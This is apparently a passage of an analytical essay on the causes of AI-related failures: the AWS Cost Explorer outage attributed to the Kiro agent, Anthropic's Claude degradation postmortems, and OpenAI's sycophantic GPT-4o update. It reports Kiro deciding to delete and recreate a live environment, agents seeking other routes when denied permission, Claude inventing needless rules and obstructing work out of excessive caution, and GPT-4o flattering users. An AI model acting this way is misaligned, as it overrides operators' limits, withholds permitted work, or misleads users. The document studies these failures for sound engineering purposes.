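In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one region of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use this service to track their spending. The exact date is not public, and the AI Incident Database's *Kiro AI Coding Tool Was Reportedly Implicated in 13-Hour AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) lists 15 December as an approximation.

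The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026 in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). The article reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro can run commands itself instead of only suggesting them. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that the service ran on. Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

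### What the two sides agree on

Amazon does not dispute the interruption, which a spokesperson confirmed to Reuters, or the involvement of AI tools, which it described to the Financial Times as a "coincidence". The main open question is what Kiro, its AI coding agent, did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment, a live system that customers use.

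| | Unnamed employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 13 hours, one system | "Brief"; one service in one of its two mainland China regions |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | No confirmation or denial |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected, owing to a misconfigured role |
| Second person's approval | The engineer did not need it, though engineers normally would | Mandatory for production access since the outage |
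| Another recent incident | It involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant | It did not affect AWS |

Amazon changed its account of the other incident. It first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the other one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

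The employees' account of the deletion is probably right, since Amazon disputed other parts of the story in detail but not this one. However, if all four sources read the same postmortem, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than a single source would be.

### At least three joint causes

If the employees are right, the outage had at least these joint causes:

- **K:** Kiro's plan to delete and recreate the environment.
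- **P:** permissions broad enough to carry out the plan in production.
- **N:** no second person had to approve it.

Each cause appears to pass the but-for test, but the evidence is better for some than for others. The evidence for K is strong, because without K a less drastic repair would have left the environment running.

Without P, AWS would have refused the command to delete, though the agent might then have tried another way. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described a similar problem with agents in general in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He said an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission does not help, he said, because it looks for another way to do the same thing.

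Without N, a reviewer would have had to read the plan and object. A plan to delete a live system is hard to miss, but reviewers get careless. Brandwine said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it.

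There may have been a fourth joint cause. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes that setting, so the engineer must have either changed the setting or approved the deletion. Amazon has not said which. Broad permissions do not show which it was, because they determine what AWS allows Kiro to do, not whether Kiro requests authorisation first. "User error" would be a good description if the engineer read the plan and approved it, but a poorer one if the engineer never saw it.

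### "Any developer tool"

Amazon's main argument was that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Let H be an engineer deleting the environment by hand and S a faulty script doing it. In Mackie's notation, outages of this kind happen when

KPN or HPN or SPN or ...

Amazon is right that HPN and SPN belong in the formula, so an agent is not necessary for this kind of failure. But an overturned oil stove could also have burned down the house in Mackie's example, and the short circuit was still a cause of the fire. Whether Kiro's action caused the outage depends on whether another sufficient set of conditions was complete that day, or would have been if Kiro had not acted.

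The argument would also imply that the access controls Amazon blames were not at fault, because services can fail when no role is misconfigured. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa and Venmo. Amazon attributed it to a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

To support its argument, Amazon would need evidence that this engineer would have deleted the environment without the agent, such as a written repair procedure that called for a rebuild or messages showing that the engineer had already decided on one. If the engineer had told Kiro to delete everything, the plan would have been the engineer's own, contrary to what the employees said.

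Quinn, a consultant and frequent critic of AWS, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro carried out a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds systems from a written template. Quinn gives no source for this detail, but it might also help Amazon's case. Some edits to a template make CloudFormation replace parts of a system automatically, so a person could have triggered the same deletion with an ordinary edit.

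With evidence of that kind, Kiro would fail the but-for test, because Cost Explorer would have gone down without it. As in other cases of pre-emption, Kiro would still be the component that carried out the deletion.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose that agents and engineers are equally reliable, and each wrongly deletes a live environment once in 10,000 changes. Unless something about the December repair made deletion tempting to anyone, an engineer doing it alone would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the environment, so Kiro would almost certainly be a but-for cause of the outage even though it was no more dangerous than a person. The rate of mistakes helps AWS decide whether to let agents make such changes, but it cannot show that an agent played no part in a particular failure.

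Amazon used similar reasoning in March 2026 about outages on its retail website. It said that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user error spread too far. By this account, the advice was one of several joint causes. It is easier here to imagine the same mistake happening without AI, since the engineer might have read the outdated page instead. But if the tool inferred something the page did not say, reading the page would have been safer.

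The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of retail incidents. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting. The removal is weak evidence about whether the reference was accurate, because it could have been deleted for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

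### "Caused by AI"

Engadget's headline attributed the outage to Amazon's AI tools, and the Financial Times story circulated under a headline about a bot that "took down Amazon Web Services", although the outage affected one service in one region. If Kiro deleted the environment, it was very probably a cause, but calling it the cause leaves out the permissions and the missing approval. Under a role without permission to delete anything in production, the same plan would at first have produced only an error message. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI.

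Two incidents in a few months also do not show that AI tools make outages more frequent. Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. At that level of use, many outages will involve work done with AI tools even if the tools cause none of them. To find out whether the tools raise the outage rate, Amazon would have to compare similar changes made with and without them.

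"AI" also covers several components. Kiro combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, context, tools and settings. The engineer adds instructions. Brandwine said that Amazon got "dramatically better results" when it explained to agents why they could not take an action and told them not to affect production. This changes the prompt but not the model. He gave no figures in the interview, but if he is right, a reckless plan may need both a certain model and a certain prompt.

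### Picking out what was abnormal

Amazon and the headline writers made different causal selections. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what leads people to pick one joint cause over another.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that people tend to pick as causes conditions that are abnormal in the circumstances, or voluntary human actions. Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires, but an oxygen leak may be the cause of a fire in a factory that takes care to keep oxygen out of a process. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. When a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion, his wife may blame the parsnips while his doctor blames the ulcer, because each takes different background conditions for granted.

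Their point about voluntary action mainly concerns deliberate harm. If an arsonist sets fire to a house, lawyers rarely look for an earlier cause. Nobody has suggested that the AWS engineer wanted to destroy the environment, so this point gives no reason to stop looking for causes at the engineer.

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the effect of norms in an experiment published in 2008. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Students rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although each had taken one pen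 and nothing in the story suggests that either pen mattered more.

The students may have been expressing blame, but that would not explain a similar pattern that Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe found in 2009 with two wires that short-circuit a machine when both touch its battery. People tended to select the wire that was not supposed to be there as the cause.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe proposed an explanation in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). They suggested that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. When people imagine that the cause is absent, they check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine that it is present, they check whether it would still bring about the outcome if other conditions varied. Let p(C) be how normal cause C seems, from 0 to 1, and p(A) the same for another cause,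 A. If both causes occurred, the strength of C is:

- **Both needed:** 1 − p(C) + p(C)p(A)
- **Either sufficient:** p(C)

If C is abnormal, with a value of 0.1, and A is normal, with a value of 0.9, the formulas give:

| | Abnormal cause C | Normal cause A |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either sufficient | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Abnormality therefore raises a cause's strength when both causes were needed and lowers it when either would have been enough. The second prediction was new, and the researchers found both effects in their experiments. In one story, a motion detector goes off when two employees arrive, one of them against instructions. People rated that employee as more of a cause if the detector needed two people, and as less of one if a single person was enough.

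The first formula also shows how a company can make one component look less important by drawing attention to another. Suppose Kiro's plan has a normality of 0.5. The plan's strength is 0.95 if the permissions seem normal (0.9) but only 0.55 if they seem abnormal (0.1), although nothing about Kiro has changed. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" could have this effect on readers even if no one intended it.

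It is unclear which condition was abnormal in December. The engineer's role may have had unusually broad permissions, while it may have been routine for Kiro to inherit whatever permissions the engineer had, so Amazon and its employees could both be right about the permissions. People who regard inheritance as normal will name the role as the cause, and people who think an agent should never have a human's permissions will name the inheritance. Hitchcock and Knobe defend singling out abnormal conditions because these are often sensible things to change. That is a reason to look at abnormal conditions first, but the other conditions are still necessary for the failure.

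### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, explained in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) why people often blame a human for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argued, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The Tempe operator may be another example, though she could have watched the road.

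Quinn similarly accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. He notes that AWS usually reports outages briefly, while Amazon published two posts in three weeks to deny that AI was to blame. This is decent evidence about Amazon's public relations, but it cannot show what caused the outage.

Experiments give some support to Elish's concern. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, but only 50 percent did when the AI had missed it too. Jurors' views of a human's failure can therefore depend heavily on what the machine did, even when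 the human's mistake is the same. The participants did not divide blame between the radiologist and the AI, and neither experiment involved coding agents.

Whether the AWS engineer was a crumple zone depends on how much control they had. They had a good deal if they switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, but much less if they did not know that a colleague had misconfigured the role. The phrase "broader than expected" makes the second case seem possible. Amazon has not said who set up the role, so "user error" and "misconfigured access controls" may refer to mistakes by different people.

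Access control is a sensible place for Amazon to act, because AWS can correct a role and then test that it no longer permits deletion, but it cannot guarantee that an agent will never again produce a bad plan. This would justify the statement "we fixed the permissions" but not the statement "not AI", because it concerns what to change rather than what caused the outage.

### What Amazon changed

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. Peer review removes N from every route in the formula, so it can stop a bad deletion by an agent, a script or a person. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding the safeguards only after the incidents is hard to square with the claim of user error. That seems unfair to Amazon, since peer review is also a standard remedy for human mistakes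 and so fits either explanation.

Amazon's later policies on agents are harder to reconcile with its first statements. According to Brandwine, by June 2026 agents at Amazon had their own identities, so logs would record when an agent had acted on someone's behalf. Amazon also capped each agent's privileges and prohibited some destructive actions outright. In November, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*).

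Employees said that in December 2025, AI tools had the same permissions as their operators. If an agent carried the same risks as any other developer tool, Amazon would have little reason to give it fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it. The later rules may only be a precaution, and neither executive tied them to the Cost Explorer outage in these reports. But the rules imply that the agent is itself a source of risk, which Amazon's claim of coincidence did not.

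## Degraded Claude responses in 2025 and 2026: finding faults that interact in deployment layers

Unlike Amazon, Claude's developer Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of its own failures. Users complained in August 2025, and again from March 2026, that Claude's work had worsened. Each time, Anthropic found three separate faults in the software around the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first episode. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers the second, which mainly concerned the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

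| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error: ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August 2025; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption: stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Three models on Anthropic's own service |
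| Token selection: the likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | From 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both); rollback began 4 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Caching bug: Claude lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
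| Length limit on Claude's replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models |

### Independent faults and joint faults

Claude kept answering throughout both episodes, but its answers were worse. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, calls such failures silent because the server reports success and passes every standard health check. Failures with two quite different structures can cause the vague, intermittent loss of quality that users notice.

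Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests go wrong. Two independent faults, A and B, may each spoil a different 100 requests. Or one joint fault may need two conditions, one present in 400 requests and the other in 500, which coincide in 200. Users can't distinguish these cases, but engineers can by making a repair. Fixing fault A leaves 100 bad responses, while removing either condition of the joint fault leaves none. After fixing A, an engineer who expects a single cause could easily conclude from the remaining complaints that the fix was wrong.

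The three problems of 2025 were independent. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and Anthropic says the reports did not point to any single cause. The overall decline in Claude's responses that August had more than one cause, although most individual bad responses probably had only one.

The routing error also interacted with a routine adjustment, made on 29 August, to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Together they sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour. If the error alone would have continued to misroute 0.8 percent, the other 15.2 percentage points needed both the error and the adjustment. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. Routing was also "sticky", so users who reached a wrong server tended to stay there while others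 saw nothing unusual.

### The missing word

The token-selection failure was a joint fault. A language model writes by computing a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast operation called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens. It can make mistakes among the unlikely ones, which should not matter.

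In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the model was set to always pick it, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, the most likely token could differ from one operation to another.

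In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also deleted the workaround "because we believed we'd solved the root cause". They had found a real cause, but the workaround had also been suppressing a second problem that nobody knew about. The compiler's version of approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

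This is masking, in which one component prevents a failure that others would otherwise produce. The failure had three joint causes:

- **B:** the latent compiler bug.
- **W:** the absence of the workaround.
- **S:** a susceptible batch size and configuration.

In Mackie's notation, BWS was a sufficient condition of the failure, and each letter stood for an INUS condition. Anthropic could have prevented the failure by changing any one of them. It restored the old code, which removed W, and later switched to an exact version of top-k, which avoided B.

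The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It restored the old code for Opus 3 because user complaints were consistent with the bug. Nobody could reproduce the failure on Sonnet 4, so Anthropic restored the old code there purely as a precaution. That was sensible, but it isn't evidence that the bug affected Sonnet 4.

### Removing conditions and adding them

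Engineers can look for the causes of a failure like this by starting with the failing system and removing one condition at a time, or by starting with a working system and adding one at a time. The table shows every combination of B, W and S. The fourth column covers the token-selection failure, and the last covers a hypothetical failure that any one condition is enough to cause.

| B: compiler bug | W: no workaround | S: susceptible batch | Failure needs all three | Any one is enough |
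|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | works | works |
| yes | no | no | works | fails |
| no | yes | no | works | fails |
| no | no | yes | works | fails |
| yes | yes | no | works | fails |
| yes | no | yes | works | fails |
| no | yes | yes | works | fails |
| yes | yes | yes | fails | fails |

If the failure occurs only when all three conditions are present, removing any one of them from the bottom row makes the system work, so three removal tests identify all three joint causes. Adding any one condition to the top row leaves the system working, so an engineer who ran only the addition tests could truthfully report that the compiler bug, the missing workaround and the batch size were each harmless on its own.

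The pattern is reversed for redundant causes, such as the two merging fires. Removing one condition from the bottom row changes nothing, but adding one to the top row immediately reveals its effect.

If X works when tested alone, that shows only that X was not sufficient to cause the failure, as with the short circuit above a bare concrete floor. A formal definition in *Causal models on probability spaces* (2019) allows for this by requiring that X and Z, as joint causes of Y, each affect Y when the other has *some* particular value. The compiler bug changes the outcome only between the last two rows, where W and S are both present, so an engineer has to test it under those conditions.

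Before the August rewrite, Anthropic's system already had the compiler bug and processed susceptible batches, so it was in the sixth row, not the top one. Deleting the workaround moved it to the eighth. Comparing the system before and after the rewrite would therefore identify only W, just as comparing the quiet night with the night of the fire identifies only what changed between them. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843), and concluded only that the circumstance that differs is the cause or "an indispensable part of the cause" (or possibly the effect). When the one thing that changed is also the newest, it is easy to forget that it may be only part of the cause.

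The compiler bug made it unusually difficult to keep everything else the same, because the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

A factorial test covers every combination of conditions, so we don't have to choose between removing conditions and adding them. With three conditions, removing one at a time and adding one at a time together cover all eight combinations. This helps in mixed cases, such as a system that fails when C is present or when A and B are both present. Removing one condition at a time from the full system never stops the failure, and adding one at a time exposes only C. But if we combine the results, we see that neither A nor B causes the failure alone, while the two together do.

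The number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and the one-at-a-time tests cover only 22 of them. Testing a selection takes less work but can miss failures. If engineers ran only the four rows of the table with an even number of conditions present, they would never see the token-selection failure. They would also need to run each row many times because Claude's output varies.

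Coincidence analysis, which applies a descendant of Mackie's theory to data, can sometimes use combinations that have already occurred. It takes a table of cases showing which factors were present and whether the outcome followed. It then looks for what *Identifying Complex Causal Dependencies in Configurational Data with Coincidence Analysis* calls a minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions, which is Mackie's "ABC or DEF or ..." without redundant parts. According to the University of Bergen's *Coincidence Analysis*, it can find bundles of joint causes even when each factor alone has at most a weak connection with the outcome. It might have recovered BWS from Anthropic's request logs, but only if the logs included the batch size and enough of the combinations had occurred.

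### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were again independent of one another. The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped between 26 March and 7 April, so a user could have had both in one session. None of the faults was active between 10 and 16 April, except perhaps for users who had not installed the fix.

Claude Code lets users set how long the model reasons before acting. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 on high occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Tests had shown that medium gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay, and Anthropic accepted that trade-off until users objected.

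The caching bug was a coding mistake in a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour. Claude normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made an edit. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once, but the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also led to separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because the program could no longer reuse its cached text.

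On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the instruction.

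That ablation started with the failing system, so it could detect a joint cause. But testing many lines on many evaluations will occasionally produce a 3 percent drop by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, though Anthropic did not publish the size of the tests.

Anthropic has not named the other prompt changes. To find them, engineers would have to keep the length limit and remove the other lines. To measure the interaction, they would need to test the prompt with the limit alone, the other changes alone, both, and neither. The published figure is a single difference, so the limit alone may have been harmless or only less harmful than in combination.

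InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user whose script countered five suspected failure modes at once and improved Claude's output. InfoQ treats the improvement as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limit, but it is weak evidence for that because any of the other four changes could have contributed.

### What the tests did not contain

The code with the caching bug passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. A test that never leaves a session idle for an hour cannot trigger the bug. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison had 11 open when he commented on the postmortem. Willison (2026), *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recent ones.

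Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in builds meant for the public. Like the December workaround, it masked a fault without fixing it. The other experiment concerned message queues and ran only inside Anthropic, which has not explained how it interfered. Many employees were also using different builds from their customers, so they were testing different combinations of conditions. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause.

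Anthropic says its evaluations missed the 2025 problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token derails one sentence and Claude corrects itself in the next, an evaluation that scores only the final answer records a success.

Tests can also contain the right conditions and still miss a small drop in performance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that engineers often make such drops harder to detect than necessary by comparing two overall scores. Suppose a model solves about half of 1,000 tasks, and its score falls by 3 percentage points after an update. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the drop looks like noise.

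But both versions attempted the same tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. Suppose 100 tasks changed result, 65 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, we would expect about 50 each way, and a split at least this bad would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. Kübler and colleagues report that such comparisons can detect drops as small as 0.3 percent. They could have helped reveal the effect of the length limit, but not a bug that the test never triggered.

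Outsiders have less information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, but two providers declined to give details of theirs. Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code, which InfoQ also describes, covered 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it. This is good evidence of a decline, but lower effort and lost reasoning could each plausibly produce the same pattern, so the audit cannot show how much each contributed.

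### Delta debugging

Engineers often know that yesterday's version worked and today's does not, with hundreds of changes in between. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes delta debugging, a method that automates the search for the changes responsible. It splits the changes in half, tests each half, and continues with a half that fails. If both halves work separately, the failure must require changes from both, so the method searches one half while keeping all of the other in place.

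Zeller's example has eight changes, of which numbers 3 and 6 cause a failure only together:

| Test | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | works | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | fails | One culprit is 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | fails | It is 3 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | fails | The other is 5 or 6 |
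| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | works | It is 6 |

The method finds both changes in seven tests, although eight changes have 256 combinations. It works because it keeps change 6 in place while searching for change 3, and vice versa. Testing each change separately would have found neither, because the failure occurs only when both are present.

Zeller tried delta debugging on a real failure. His program DDD, a graphical interface to the debugger GDB, stopped passing arguments correctly when GDB moved from version 4.16 to 4.17. About 178,000 lines had changed. Zeller's software grouped them into 8,721 changes, and trying each one separately would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging needed 470 tests and 48 hours. When it kept related changes together, such as those in the same directory, it needed 289 tests and 20 hours.

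Both searches found the same line. In one message, GDB's developers had replaced "arguments" with "argument list". The new wording was better English, but DDD could parse only the old wording.

The new message and DDD's inability to read it were both causes of the failure. Delta debugging identified only the message because Zeller had let only GDB vary, which put DDD in the causal field. He first reversed the change in GDB and later upgraded DDD to handle the new wording. If Anthropic had run delta debugging on its August 2025 changes, the method should likewise have identified the deletion of the workaround, but it could not have identified the compiler bug, because both versions contained it.

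The basic algorithm finds a minimal set of changes if three assumptions hold. First, adding changes must never make a failure disappear, so no change can mask it. Second, the failure must not have two separate sufficient sets. If it does, the algorithm finds only one, and the engineer has to revert those changes and search again. Third, every combination must give a clear result. In the GDB search, most of the early combinations did not, often because a program with only some of the changes would not build.

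*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a later version that guarantees only that no single change can be dropped from the result while the failure remains. Suppose one change renames a function and another updates the code that calls it. Reverting either alone produces a program that won't build, so both stay in the result, though reverting them together might show that neither contributed to the failure. Ablations of a deployed AI system have the same weakness when two components depend on each other.

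Claude's faults are also harder to find because they occur at random. If a fault spoils one response in ten, a single test of the faulty system will pass 90 percent of the time and send the search into the wrong half. Running each combination thirty times reduces that risk to about 4 percent but requires thirty times as many tests.

A newer method compares the failing software with a different program that runs the same model correctly. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. The causes were spread fairly evenly across the software, from its general logic to the rounding of numbers. One error cut a model's score on a benchmark by nearly 30 percent, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. The paper's tool, also called Ekka, compares the two programs' intermediate results and looks for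 the first component where they begin to differ persistently. It found the cause on the first attempt in 80 percent of the errors it was tested on. Like Zeller's method, it identifies a place where the two runs differ, but the fault there may cause the failure only in combination with another fault elsewhere. Ekka also has to record the program's intermediate results, which might have made Anthropic's compiler bug disappear.

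### "The models themselves were not to blame"

Willison blamed the harness rather than the models for the 2026 episode. The evidence supports him about what had changed. Anthropic says that its API, which developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected. Lower effort and the caching bug both began while Claude Code users still had the same models, so a change in the models cannot explain the decline in March.

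The comparison is harder for April because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and the length limit on the same day. Users who switched models that morning received both, so they could not separate the two effects from their impressions before and after. The ablation separated them by removing the limit while keeping the model the same.

However, the fact that the models had not changed does not rule them out as a cause. Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 was more verbose than its predecessor. Without that verbosity, there would probably have been no limit, so it was a but-for cause of the harm. The verbosity was not needed for the limit to lower the score, though, since Opus 4.6 suffered the same drop. Users of Opus 4.6 were affected by a limit written with Opus 4.7 in mind, and Anthropic has since told its developers to confine such changes to the model they are meant for.

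The lower effort setting was also a response to a model's behaviour, the long delays of Opus 4.6. How much a model's responses worsen when it reasons or writes less also depends partly on the model. Fixing the harness still made sense, because Anthropic could reverse a setting or delete a line of the prompt within days.

Some customers suspected instead that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports the company's reply that the problems had "specific technical causes". Those causes are well documented, but they don't rule out a shortage, which could have been one reason for choosing a lower default or clearing old reasoning. Anthropic gave delays and users' own limits as its reasons, and it denies deliberately degrading its models. The postmortem has no evidence that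 would settle what motivated the decisions.

Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Such small differences between models are poor evidence that one product declined over a month.

Anthropic has since blamed a model's own behaviour for some complaints. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports on users who said that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic acknowledged that hidden restrictions, which the company withdrew after two days, had altered some answers after the launch of the Fable 5 model. He attributed other complaints to "excessive caution", saying that Claude may invent rules for itself during a long task and keep following them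 after they stop being useful. Anthropic is working on a fix for future versions and meanwhile advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the ones it no longer needs. If that works, a change to the prompt will prevent a failure that Anthropic attributes to the model.

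## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT: tracing a behaviour to one part of training

Anthropic could fix its settings and prompts within days. A habit that a model learned in training is harder to remove, because no separate part of the model contains it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each stage adjusts the same ones. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

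OpenAI has published investigations of two habits its models picked up in training: flattery and mentioning goblins. The company suspected a particular reward signal in both cases, but has much better evidence for the goblins.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

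OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it gave a more complicated account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had previously kept flattery in check.

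For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.8 points. With one change the honest answer is ahead by 1.2 points, with two it is ahead by 0.4, and with all three the flattering answer wins by 0.4. Removing any one of the three would put the honest answer back ahead, so each change passes the but-for test even though it is harmless alone.

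Now suppose each change favours flattery by 1.2 points. Each is still harmless alone, but any two together are enough to cause flattery. As with the three equal fires, reverting any one change would leave the model flattering. Each change would therefore seem not to matter, whether an engineer tested it alone or reverted it alone. The engineer would have to compare the two sets of results to see that any two changes are enough.

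Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an ablation that separates the changes. The rollback reversed them all at once, so it shows only that something in the update was a cause. OpenAI was accordingly cautious, writing that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The finding that each change had looked beneficial is also weaker than it seems. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for sycophancy, so a single change could have made the model more flattering without anyone noticing. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so a model trained to earn approval would probably do well in them. Some expert testers felt the model's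 behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

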